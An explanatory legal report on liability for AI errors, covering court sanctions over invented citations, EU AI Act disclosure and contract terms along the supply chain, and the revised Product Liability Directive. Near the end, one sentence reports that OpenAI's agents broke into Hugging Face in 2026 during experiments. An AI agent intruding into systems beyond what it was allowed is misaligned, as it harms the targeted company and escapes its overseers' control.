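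Court sanctions over AI misuse show how responsibility can be split between employer and employee. In December 2025, an Illinois court ordered a law firm to pay $50,000 and one of its lawyers $10,000 over false citations, according to Klemchuk's *Sanctions for Misuse of AI in Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes another case, in which the court spared a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The lawyer at fault, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, had to pay $2,500 himself. When he learned that quotations in his filing did not exist, he only removed the quotation marks, so the filing still misdescribed the cases.

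It seems fair to treat a firm that trains its staff more leniently than one that does nothing, but if a written policy is enough to protect the firm, it has little reason to check whether the policy works. In this case, the policy did not prevent an error by one of the people who should have known it best.

Universities can also punish conduct that AI law does not regulate. The European Commission cites students using AI to write their homework as an example of private use, so the EU AI Act places no deployer duties on them. Their university may still treat this use as misconduct if its rules prohibit AI or if students fail to disclose it when required. In Vietnam, national law itself requires people who use AI in scientific research to respect research integrity and prevent plagiarism.

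### Lawyers and invented citations

Courts have the longest public record of enforcing a duty to check AI output, mostly under rules older than generative AI. In US federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets judges punish lawyers, and people who represent themselves, for misrepresenting the law. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case that drew national attention, lawyers used ChatGPT to draft a filing and did not check its citations, nine of which were to cases that did not exist. The lawyers also tried to hide where the cases had come from, and the court imposed a $5,000 penalty.

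The penalty was meant to warn others. In *Harboring No Hallucinations*, Rodriguez (2026) reviewed later Rule 11 decisions and found that judges fined individual lawyers $250 to $7,500, while some imposed no sanction, and concluded that the sanctions have failed to deter lawyers.

The number of cases has grown. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It had an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) gives a tracker total of 2,203 by October 2026, including 1,264 from 2026. A separate tracker for Britain reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases that month, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*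 (Lee, 2026).

These figures include many cases in which no lawyer was punished. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, broke down the database as it stood in mid-October. Of 1,492 US entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyer entries recorded a professional sanction, and 158 recorded a payment of more than a dollar. The median payment was $3,000, but some payments included the other side's legal fees.

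| Year | US entries involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to about 10 October | 361 |

At this pace, 2026 would end with about 465 entries, more than twice the 2025 figure. Growth has slowed from the fifteenfold increase between 2024 and 2025, though later additions could change that comparison. Demir's figures imply 939 matters from before 2026, over 200 more than the database held at the end of December 2025, so Charlotin must have added many older decisions since then.

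The count shows that sanctions have not stopped the practice, but not whether they have reduced it. Nobody knows how many lawyers used AI and checked the results properly. In a 2025 survey that Rodriguez cites, 54% of lawyers at private American firms used generative AI at work for at least one purpose. If use is rising quickly, the number of bad filings could double even as the average user becomes more careful. Judges and opposing lawyers may also have become better at spotting false citations.

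A simple calculation suggests why a modest fine might deter few people. Suppose checking a filing takes an hour that the lawyer could otherwise bill at $300. A $3,000 fine outweighs the saving only if skipping the check brings at least a 10% chance of the fine:

$300 ÷ $3,000 = 0.10

Many lawyers probably think their own risk is lower than that. The calculation also understates the full penalty, because suspension or a damaged reputation can harm a lawyer far more than the fine. But it assumes that lawyers weigh the risk at all, and no fine will deter someone who doesn't realise that the tool invents cases.

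Courts have begun to impose heavier penalties. ComplexDiscovery reports that the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each over briefs with more than two dozen incorrect, misrepresented or invented citations. Oregon's courts have used a formula based on the number of false citations and quotations, so lawyers can estimate the fine in advance. In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The European Court of Human Rights has barred a Romanian lawyer for two years over submissions that cited non-existent cases and attributed invented paragraphs to real judgments, according to Scottish Legal News' *ECtHR bars Romanian lawyer for two years over AI-generated citations*.

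Courts impose some of these penalties as much for dishonesty as for carelessness. The Ninth Circuit wrote that it might have imposed lesser sanctions if the lawyers had admitted using AI and apologised when they corrected their filing. That gives lawyers a strong reason to admit mistakes, which helps the court, but a weaker reason to check their filings beforehand.

Rodriguez proposes removing Rule 11's "safe harbour", which lets a party withdraw a challenged filing before the other side asks the court for sanctions. A lawyer who cites an invented case can sometimes escape punishment by withdrawing the filing once an opponent notices. Rodriguez would also give judges more freedom to compensate the opponent for the time spent finding the error. Demir reports that the State Bar of California has proposed an explicit duty to verify that citations exist and are accurate, and that Texas has proposed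 requiring anyone who signs a filing to represent that its citations are not fabricated.

The duty to check may extend to an opponent's filings. ABA Journal reports that courts in Mississippi and Chicago have faulted lawyers for missing fake citations in their opponents' papers. A member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee called sanctions for this a "slippery slope", since those lawyers' own submissions were accurate. Such a duty would help judges, but it would make clients pay part of the cost of an opposing lawyer's carelessness.

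### Can users check what AI tells them?

The argument for user duties is convincing when a lawyer cites court cases that an AI tool invented. The lawyer chose the tool, knows what the citation is supposed to prove, and can look it up before anyone relies on it. The developer cannot read every filing in advance. A similar argument applies to deliberate misuse, because a person who makes a fake video of a mayor knows whether it is meant as a joke or a fraud, and the app's provider usually doesn't.

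People without lawyers are in a much worse position than lawyers. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) points out that they lack access to commercial legal databases and often do not know that AI can invent cases. They have the most to gain from cheap legal help but are the least able to check it. A rule that makes the signer responsible treats both groups alike. A court could reduce the unfairness by warning people when they file and giving them a free way to look up cases.

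Even a trained user may find some errors hard to catch. In 933 of the court matters that Demir counts, somebody cited a real case for a proposition it did not support. Catching that mistake requires reading the judgment, not just looking up the case name. Specialist tools reduce the risk but do not remove it. A preregistered evaluation by Magesh and colleagues (2025), which Demir cites, found that commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.

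Suppose a lawyer bases a brief on 20 answers from such a tool, each with a 17% chance of containing an error, and the errors are independent. Without any checking, the chance of at least one error is:

1 − 0.83²⁰ ≈ 98%

If the lawyer catches nine errors in ten, each answer still has a 1.7% chance of an undetected error, and the chance that the brief contains at least one is:

1 − 0.983²⁰ ≈ 29%

A tool with half the error rate would lower this to about 16%, with no extra work by the lawyer. These figures show that careful checking by users cannot fully make up for an unreliable tool. They are not estimates of how often filings go wrong, because real errors vary in seriousness and some never reach a brief.

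Catching nine errors in ten may also be optimistic. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to score 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right score in about 80% of cases when the suggestion was right, but in only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

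Written work has a similar problem. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with 758 management consultants. For one task, they chose a business problem that GPT-4 was likely to get wrong. Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than those without it. Today's models would solve many of the problems GPT-4 got wrong, but they may be harder to check because their remaining errors are rarer and less obvious.

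Telling people that they are using AI doesn't necessarily stop them from trusting false answers. The Commission describes the EU's chatbot notice as a way to prevent over-reliance and help people decide how far to trust an answer, but the lawyers in *Mata* knew they were using ChatGPT and trusted it anyway. A notice helps someone who thinks they are talking to a bank employee, but it does not show which sentence in an answer is false.

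### Do user duties relieve developers?

If courts and regulators expect users to catch errors, a developer may have less reason to prevent them. It can put a warning under every answer and blame any harm on the user's failure to read it. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues against this approach. It draws on a physics-based analysis of how language models work to describe a mechanism that can make output flip from reliable to fabricated at a calculable step, and argues that this makes falsehoods a foreseeable engineering risk.

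The argument holds without the physics because developers can foresee false answers, which researchers have measured repeatedly, and control some of the causes. Developers, unlike users, can change how a model is trained. Demir cites Kalai and colleagues, who trace part of the problem to training and evaluation that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

Demir's own experiment tested how readily models guess, using 5,314 questions from American court opinions. For each question, models had to identify which of several legal holdings the court had cited a case to support. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was that none applied. Six generative models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of these questions. The study used mostly small, cheap models at low reasoning settings, so the best models might do better.

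Four other models in the experiment were "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious picked a wrong holding 30% of the time, but chose none in 26% of the questions that had a right answer. Using two models together worked better. When Demir accepted the best generative model's answer only if a decision model agreed, the number of wrong citations halved, and a person reviewed the remaining questions.

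With this kind of safeguard, the user checks only the answers on which the models disagree, instead of checking everything. A large law firm could build one itself, but the company that sells the research tool could include it for every customer, including those who could not build their own, such as someone fighting an eviction without a lawyer.

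## What developers must tell deployers, and what contracts shift between them

A bank can guard against a weakness in its AI loan assistant only if it knows about the weakness, which the company that trained the model may have discovered months earlier. A law that divides duties among companies therefore also has to specify what they must tell each other.

Suppose the bank operates in northern Spain, where some customers write to the assistant in Basque. Basque counts in twenties, so its word for seventy means "three twenties and ten". The developer's tests show that the model often drops the "and ten". The assistant would then record a salary of €70,000 as €60,000, and the bank might refuse a loan that the applicant could afford. A loan officer could prevent this by checking Basque figures by hand, but only if they knew about the problem.

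### From the developer to the software firm

The EU has separate rules for a developer's test results and the documents it gives customers. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the results belong in technical documentation that the AI Office and national authorities can request. Firms that build on the model get other documents, which must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and let them meet their own duties under the Act.

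The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of those documents, including the model's intended tasks, its usage policy, the number of parameters, and the type and origin of the training data. The list has no entry for test results or performance by language, so a developer could complete every item without mentioning Basque. Leaving it out would probably still break the general requirement to explain the model's limitations, but the software firm couldn't object until it discovered the omission.

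In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) is more optimistic, concluding that the Act ensures downstream firms get the information they need. He compares the required documents to model cards, which are standard summaries that include a model's known failures and its performance for different groups. Annex XII requires neither, so the comparison overstates what developers must disclose under it.

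The developer may not know about the failure either. Wang and colleagues note that tests of general-purpose models typically use multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. A developer that tested its model's Basque this way might never see the model misread a salary.

Developers can also withhold this information as a trade secret, because Article 53 protects confidential business information. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, notes that suppliers may regard performance data as commercially sensitive. This is a weak reason to withhold the Basque result, since the developer can warn customers about it without revealing test questions or training data. The open-source exemption goes further, leaving downstream firms with no right to these documents under Article 53 unless the model has systemic risk.

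### What the written agreement adds

Article 25(4) gives the software firm another way to get the information. The provider of a high-risk system and each company that supplies part of it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the supplier will give. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25* expressly covers suppliers of AI models. It exempts open-source tools and components, but not general-purpose models. The developer of an open-source model could therefore be exempt from Article 53 and still need a written agreement with the software firm. In practice, a firm that downloads a model usually accepts the licence and never deals with the developer.

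A paying customer may have no contract with the developer either. Many firms use models hosted by a cloud company, and Schnurr points out that such a firm may not even be able to identify everyone further up the supply chain. He wants information to pass through existing contracts, from the developer to the cloud company and then to the firm. That is more practical than a separate agreement with every supplier, but Article 25(4) has almost nothing on what the developer owes the cloud company, a gap Schnurr wants official guidance to fill.

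He also thinks suppliers should be able to rule out high-risk uses in their terms, and so avoid the duty to cooperate, unless they knew about such a use and accepted it. Article 25(4) contains no such opt-out. The proposal makes sense for a translation website whose owner doesn't know that an AI agent using it handles loans, because nobody can sign an agreement in advance about a connection the agent makes while working. But the opt-out would give model developers a reason not to find out what their customers are building. Like Schnurr's paper on changing AI systems, this paper belongs to a series with industry support.

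### From the software firm to the loan officer

The rules for the next step address the Basque problem better. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its tested level of accuracy and any known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. The instructions must also state how the system performs for particular groups, but only "when appropriate".

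If the developer has told the software firm about the problem with Basque, the warning clearly belongs in the instructions. Otherwise, the firm can include it only if its own tests reveal the problem. A firm that sells to a bank in Bilbao should foresee that customers will write in Basque, and should test for it, but one that sells the same product all over Europe may not think of every regional language.

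Article 26 then requires the bank to follow the instructions and train the people who oversee the assistant. Without that training, the loan officer may not learn of a warning in a manual that only the compliance department reads.

Each handover is another chance to lose the information. Suppose the developer, the software firm and the bank each pass the warning on nine times out of ten. The chance that it reaches the loan officer is:

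0.9³ ≈ 73%

Adding a cloud company to the chain lowers the chance to about 66%. The nine-in-ten figure is only an illustration, but even careful companies can lose a good deal of information as they pass it along.

### Reports back up the chain

If no warning arrives and the loan officer spots the mistake when an applicant brings in payslips, the bank must tell the software firm. The firm has to analyse such information under Article 72, and report and investigate serious incidents under Article 73. One misread salary would probably not count as a serious incident, but a pattern of wrongly refusing Basque speakers might if it broke equality law.

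Neither article requires the software firm to tell the model developer. Schnurr adds that Article 73 does not require suppliers to help with the investigation, so their help depends on the agreement under Article 25(4). The firm may also be unable to tell whether the developer's latest update caused the problem, because a company that uses a model over the internet typically can't see the developer's logs.

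Another bank's assistant could make the same mistake if it uses the same model. Schnurr suggests that suppliers tell customers about serious incidents in other products that use the same component, and that the industry set up a shared incident database, as aviation and cybersecurity have done. The database could include products outside the high-risk areas, such as a budgeting app that misreads the same numbers.

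### Disclosure rules in South Korea and the United States

South Korea and several American jurisdictions also regulate what developers disclose, but the information does not always go to the deployer.

| Rule | What the developer must provide | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 53 | Documents explaining the model's capabilities and limitations | Firms that build on the model |
| EU, Article 13 | Instructions, including known circumstances that affect accuracy | Deployers |
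| South Korea, high-impact AI | Training | Companies that operate the system |
| South Korea, frontier models | Documents on risk management and incident response | Science ministry |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Documentation on intended uses, training data and known limitations; notice of material updates | Deployers |
| New York State, from January 2027 | Report including the model's supported languages | The public |
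| New York City, hiring tools | Nothing | Nobody |

Colorado's duty to disclose "known limitations" would clearly cover a language failure, but that duty would fall on the software firm that sells the assistant for lending, and probably not on the model developer that ran the tests.

South Korea's rules have a similar weakness. The software firm would probably have to train the bank, but it could do so without knowing more about the model than its European counterpart does.

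New York State's public reports could help a firm that has no contract with the developer. If Basque were missing from the list of supported languages, the firm would know to test the model in Basque. The list wouldn't help if the developer included Basque despite poor test results.

### Why a biased hiring result is hard to trace

Knowing each component's weaknesses may not be enough to explain what the whole system does. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) examine this problem in hiring in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*. They searched three academic databases for work on hiring tools, bias and accountability, and added audit reports and industry analyses. They also compared the EU AI Act, New York City's law on hiring tools, and Colorado's 2024 act, since repealed. They illustrated their argument with a fictional case and did not trace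 bias through a real company's suppliers.

In one scenario, an employer licenses a CV-screening platform. The platform's vendor later buys the company that developed its matching model, and the version in use is no longer the one described in the original fairness documents. A recruiter notices that the platform is rejecting a disproportionate number of candidates from certain groups. The vendor blames the employer's pass mark, and the employer blames how the model weighs candidates' qualities. Neither can see the design choices the model's developer made before the sale. The employer's annual audit had tested the components separately and found nothing wrong.

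Suppose a program that scores CVs misses a foreign qualification and gives a candidate 67 instead of 72. With a pass mark of 65, the candidate still gets an interview. If the employer raises the mark to 70, the same mistake leads to a rejection. The candidate would have passed if the program had read the CV correctly or the employer had kept the lower mark, so the developer and the employer can each blame the other.

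Suppliers may also use different definitions of fairness. One might remove information such as sex or race, while another might try to select equal shares of each group. The employer might apply the American four-fifths rule, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that the combined system can discriminate even when every component passes its own test.

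They also argue that no single company could see enough to audit the whole system, even if all of them cooperated, but a literature review cannot establish that. With full access, an auditor could run the same CVs through the system repeatedly, changing one component at a time. In the example above, this would show that both the misread qualification and the higher pass mark contributed to the rejection. The law or a contract would still have to settle which company should fix the problem.

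In practice, auditors often lack such access. New York City's law places every duty on the employer, and vendors may cite trade secrets and refuse to take part in an audit. An analysis cited by Sharma and Molamohammadi examined 116 audits filed under the law and found missing demographic data and opaque methods.

### What standard terms do

Contracts can require disclosures that the law does not, but suppliers usually write the standard terms, which can leave most of the risk with the customer.

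A developer's usage policy sets out what customers may not do with its model. If the policy bans credit decisions, the software firm breaks its contract with the developer by selling the assistant for lending. The developer can then cut off access, and the bank loses the assistant even though it may never have seen that contract.

In its warranty, a developer might promise that its model will work substantially as the documentation describes, and exclude every other promise. If the documentation doesn't mention Basque, the model can misread a salary in a Basque document without breaking that promise. Thin documentation therefore gives a customer less information and weaker contractual rights.

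A liability cap limits how much the supplier pays if something goes wrong. Suppose a lender pays €20,000 a year for its assistant, and the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees. The lender then has to re-examine 1,000 refused applications at €80 each. Even if the supplier is at fault, the lender can recover at most a quarter of the cost:

€20,000 ÷ (1,000 × €80) = 25%

An indemnity is a promise to cover the cost of a third party's claim. The SCL AI Group's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024), a set of sample terms, includes an indemnity for intellectual property infringement. That indemnity would help the bank if a newspaper sued over text that the assistant had copied, but not if an applicant complained of discrimination.

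Contracts also often fail to cover updates. Sharma and Molamohammadi report that contracts rarely require a hiring system to be as fair after the vendor changes it as it was before. A new version of the loan assistant might fix the mistakes in Basque but introduce others in Galician, and the bank would have to accept both changes or stop using the product.

### When a small lender cannot get the information

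A large bank can refuse to sign a contract for an AI assistant until the software firm provides test results for every language its customers use. A lender with one credit manager probably has to accept the standard terms or do without the assistant. The lender's legal duties are much the same as the bank's. In the EU, it must assess which groups the assistant could harm and monitor how the assistant works. Colorado's draft rules would presume that it knows where its vendors got their data. None of these duties gives the lender a right to see the model developer's tests.

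A compensation claim would not solve this problem, because the money would arrive after the harm and would not show which applicants the assistant had misread.

The lender can still run tests of its own, and these are cheap once it knows what to look for. If the assistant misreads one Basque salary in five, 20 sample messages have a 99% chance of revealing the problem:

1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 99%

Without a warning from the developer, the lender might have to test many languages, document types and kinds of income before finding the fault. A one-sentence warning could save most of that work, which is a good reason to place the duty to disclose on whichever company already has the test results.

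### Proposed remedies

Article 25(4) allows the AI Office to publish free model contract terms for high-risk providers and their suppliers. These would save small firms some legal fees and help them work out what to ask for. But they would be voluntary, so a developer that refuses to negotiate could ignore them. In June 2026, the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to Schnurr.

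The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) provides clauses for public buyers, but it is a working document and does not represent the Commission's official position. The law firm Cooley suggests in *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU* that private organisations can use the clauses too. Sanchez-Graells objects in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that they are not a complete contract and that the Commission's commentary gives little help with fitting them into one. A small lender would probably still need a lawyer to do that.

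Schnurr recommends that contracts distinguish between information that suppliers send without being asked and information that customers request. The Basque failure belongs in the first category, because a customer who has never heard of it won't ask. He also recommends publishing information that is neither sensitive nor specific to one customer. If a developer with 5,000 business customers spends four hours answering each one's questions about languages, the total is 20,000 hours, or about twelve people's work for a year. A published table of results by language would answer most of those questions.

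Schnurr suggests that suppliers could report highly sensitive information, such as security flaws, to a regulator or a trusted third party instead of the customer. Article 25(4) does not currently provide for either option.

Downstream firms can also complain to the European Commission, whose *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts complaints that a model developer has broken Articles 53 to 55. The firm must sign its complaint, so it cannot stay anonymous to the Commission, and it may hesitate to accuse a supplier on which its whole product depends. Article 89, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires the firm to give reasons, which is difficult when the complaint is that the developer has withheld information. An employee of the developer might be better placed to complain. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint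 routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes a separate whistleblower tool that lets eligible professionals report anonymously.

The bank cannot use the downstream channel unless it is the provider of a system built on the model. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, which is open to people and organisations generally, excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55. The bank could complain to a national authority about the software firm's instructions, but this would achieve little if the firm never received the test results.

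A more direct remedy would be to change Annex XII, which Article 53 lets the Commission amend as technology develops, without a new law. The Commission could add known failures and test results by language to the minimum information developers must provide, so that the software firm would receive the Basque result without asking. Firms that build on exempt open-source models would still have to find such problems themselves or rely on whatever the developer chose to publish.

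## Who pays when someone is harmed

A complaint to a regulator may get a faulty loan assistant corrected, but it doesn't compensate an applicant who has already lost a house because of the fault. For that, the applicant has to bring a legal claim, and a court then decides which companies in the supply chain must pay.

Suppose the misread Basque salary leads the bank to refuse a mortgage that the customer could afford. The purchase falls through, and the customer loses a €10,000 deposit.

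### Negligence, strict liability and shared liability

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and so causes harm it could have foreseen. All three companies may have been careless. The developer knew from its tests that the model misread Basque numbers and told nobody. The software firm sold the assistant to a bank in Bilbao without testing it in Basque. The bank's loan officer had payslips showing the right salary but didn't read them. The customer would have to prove each failure, mostly from documents only the companies hold. Many legal systems also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses when the two sides had no contract or similar relationship. The customer has dealt only with the bank, so the bank is the easiest to sue.

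Lawyers disagree about how much of what AI does is foreseeable. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who suggests that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable or transparent. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that a defendant need only foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens, so a company that deploys an unpredictable agent cannot use that as a defence. Their argument is the better one when a model misreads a salary, because banks and software firms know that language models make mistakes with figures. It is less convincing when an agent causes a kind of harm that nobody has seen before.

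Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defect in its product even if it was careful, so the customer would no longer have to show who had been careless. But strict liability usually covers only certain kinds of harm, such as injury and property damage, so it probably wouldn't cover a lost deposit.

When several companies are liable for the same loss, liability rules also determine how much the customer can collect from each. Suppose a court finds all three negligent and attributes 40% of the loss to the developer, 35% to the software firm and 25% to the bank. Under separate liability, each company owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the customer can collect the whole €10,000 from any of them, and that company can then recover the others' shares. The difference matters most if one company is insolvent, because under separate liability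 the customer may be unable to collect that company's share.

| Rule | Is the software firm solvent? | Customer receives | Bank finally bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate liability | Yes | €10,000, from three companies | €2,500 |
| Separate liability | No | €6,500 | €2,500 |
| Joint and several | Yes | €10,000, from the bank if the customer chooses | €2,500 |
| Joint and several | No | €10,000 | €3,846 to €6,000 |

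The last range depends on whether the developer has to share the insolvent firm's €3,500 with the bank. Contracts can change how the companies split the loss. If the software firm is solvent but its contract caps its total liability at €20,000, six customers with the same loss would be enough to exceed it, and the bank would bear the rest. The customer's own conduct can also reduce compensation. Someone who saw the wrong salary on the screen and confirmed it might receive, say, a fifth less.

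In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal made the deployer pay. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. As Blycha and colleagues note, the tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. It held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but a bank whose assistant misquoted a loan fee would struggle to show that its case was different.

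An AI agent might go further and commit the bank to a loan. Reed and colleagues cite a model law on automated contracting from UNCITRAL, the United Nations' trade law body, which countries can choose whether to adopt. It makes the user of an automated system responsible for the system's transactions unless the other party knew, or ought to have known, that the system was acting in an unintended way. Under this rule, a bank whose agent offered a loan at 3% instead of 3.5% would probably have to honour the offer, but a customer offered 0.03% ought to suspect a mistake.

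### Software as a product in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), extends strict liability to software. It applies to products put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. Its recitals include software accessed through the cloud and treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

The directive would not help the customer who lost the deposit. It covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. Under recital 24, pure economic loss and discrimination do not by themselves create liability, so a wrongly refused applicant must still rely on contract, negligence, equality or data protection law. The same problem arises when AI agents handle money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports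 that JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear the losses its AI agent causes, and that the directive does not compensate people for lost money.

If the assistant is part of the bank's phone app and a faulty update makes it delete a customer's family photos, the directive covers the cost of recovering them, say €400.

| Party | When it is liable for the lost photos | A possible defence |
|---|---|---|
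| Model developer | Its model is a defective component that made the assistant defective | The defect came from the software firm's design or instructions |
| Software firm | The assistant is defective, even if a component it chose caused the defect | Nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time |
| Bank that presents the assistant as its own product | On the same terms as the software firm | The same |
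| Bank that only distributes the software firm's product | Asked by the customer, it fails for a month to name a responsible company in the EU or its own supplier | It names one in time |

The model developer's position is the least clear, since the recitals do not mention providers of general-purpose models. But the directive defines a component as any tangible or intangible item that is part of a product or connected to it, and a model inside an assistant fits that definition. The outcome may depend on why the photos disappeared. If the software firm had instructed the assistant to free up storage and let it delete anything, the developer could blame the firm's design. That defence would be much weaker if the model had deleted the photos despite a clear instruction not to.

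Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially. If a software firm builds such a model into an assistant, the firm, not the model's creators, is liable for the model's defects. The exemption does not apply when a company supplies the software in exchange for money, or for personal data that it uses for more than improving the software's security or compatibility.

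A manufacturer can normally avoid liability for a defect that arose after the sale. This defence does not apply if software or a missing safety update caused the defect while the manufacturer still controlled the product. The ability to send updates counts as control, so an online assistant may stay under its maker's control for as long as people use it.

The directive also divides responsibility for modified products differently from the AI Act. A bank that substantially modifies the assistant without the software firm's consent and then offers it to customers becomes a manufacturer. It has a defence if the defect lies in a part the modification did not affect. The software firm stops being the provider of that version under the AI Act, but it can still be liable under the directive for a defect it built in. If the firm had authorised the modification, it would find it even harder to argue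 that the bank was responsible.

### Proving a defect in a system nobody can see into

A claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes each easier to prove. Once the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

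The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, which would probably cover the deleted photos. It does the same when the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. A breach of the AI Act could therefore help some claimants, although its high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027 at the earliest. Once a claimant has established the defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if that kind of defect typically leads to that kind of damage.

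These presumptions may not help someone who falls ill after months of slightly wrong advice from a health assistant, since nothing obviously malfunctioned and the illness could have other causes. But if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the illness, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Rebuttable presumptions are a sensible answer to scattered knowledge because they give the company that holds the test results a reason to produce them.

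After compensating the injured person, a company can seek contributions from others liable for the same damage. No contract can limit what the injured person may claim, but the companies can allocate the cost among themselves. Under the directive, a manufacturer that has agreed by contract not to seek contributions from a small software supplier cannot do so later. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that the German and Slovak drafts left this rule out. The German government considered it unnecessary because contract law already allows such a waiver.

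### National laws at the December deadline

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many will miss that date. With less than four months left, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no publicly known progress.

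Germany has since joined the three. Its parliament passed the new law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. On 4 December, Austria still had only a ministry's draft, with no government bill before parliament. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a new law in November, but Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) says the law is proposed to start on 1 January 2027, more than three weeks after the deadline.

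The delay matters because a directive does not itself impose duties on private companies. Spain was among the five countries with no known progress in August. If it does not pass a new law in time, a customer in Bilbao whose photos vanish will have to sue under the old Spanish rules. Spanish judges must interpret those rules in line with the directive as far as they can, and the customer might be able to claim against the state for the delay, but either route would be harder than suing the software firm under a clear statute.

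The national laws will also differ after they take effect. Most of the countries that Freeman and colleagues examined keep the defence for defects that nobody could have discovered, while Finland's draft excludes it. This defence could matter a lot for AI, since a model may have abilities and failures that its developer did not expect. The defence should not excuse the mistake with Basque numbers, which an ordinary test would reveal. Reed Smith adds that Finland and Sweden propose less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which might let more claimants rely on the presumption for complex cases. It is uncertain whether the directive permits this, since it generally forbids stricter or more lenient national rules.

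### The liability proposal that the Commission withdrew

The European Commission had proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, let courts presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. It also covered harms other than injury and damage to property or data, so it could have helped the mortgage applicant.

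In its 2025 work programme, the Commission said it was dropping the proposed directive because it foresaw no agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. In October 2026, the Socialist MEP Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive to be reinstated. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right MEP who had led Parliament's work on the AI omnibus, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook.

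Kokalari's reply doesn't resolve the applicant's problem. The AI Act lets authorities fine a company or order it to change its product, but it doesn't give the applicant a right to claim the €10,000. Reviving the 2022 proposal wouldn't guarantee payment either, since the applicant would still have to show that someone was at fault.

Kim van Sparrentak, a Green MEP, wants a new act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Her case is stronger for those stages, because the Product Liability Directive does little for the victims of experiments. A company that has neither marketed a model nor put it into service has a complete defence under the directive, and only natural persons can claim. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face would therefore have had to rely on other laws. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues in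 *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that such incidents show that neither people nor European businesses are fully protected when large AI companies run harmful experiments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc.

### Fault-based rules in Japan and China

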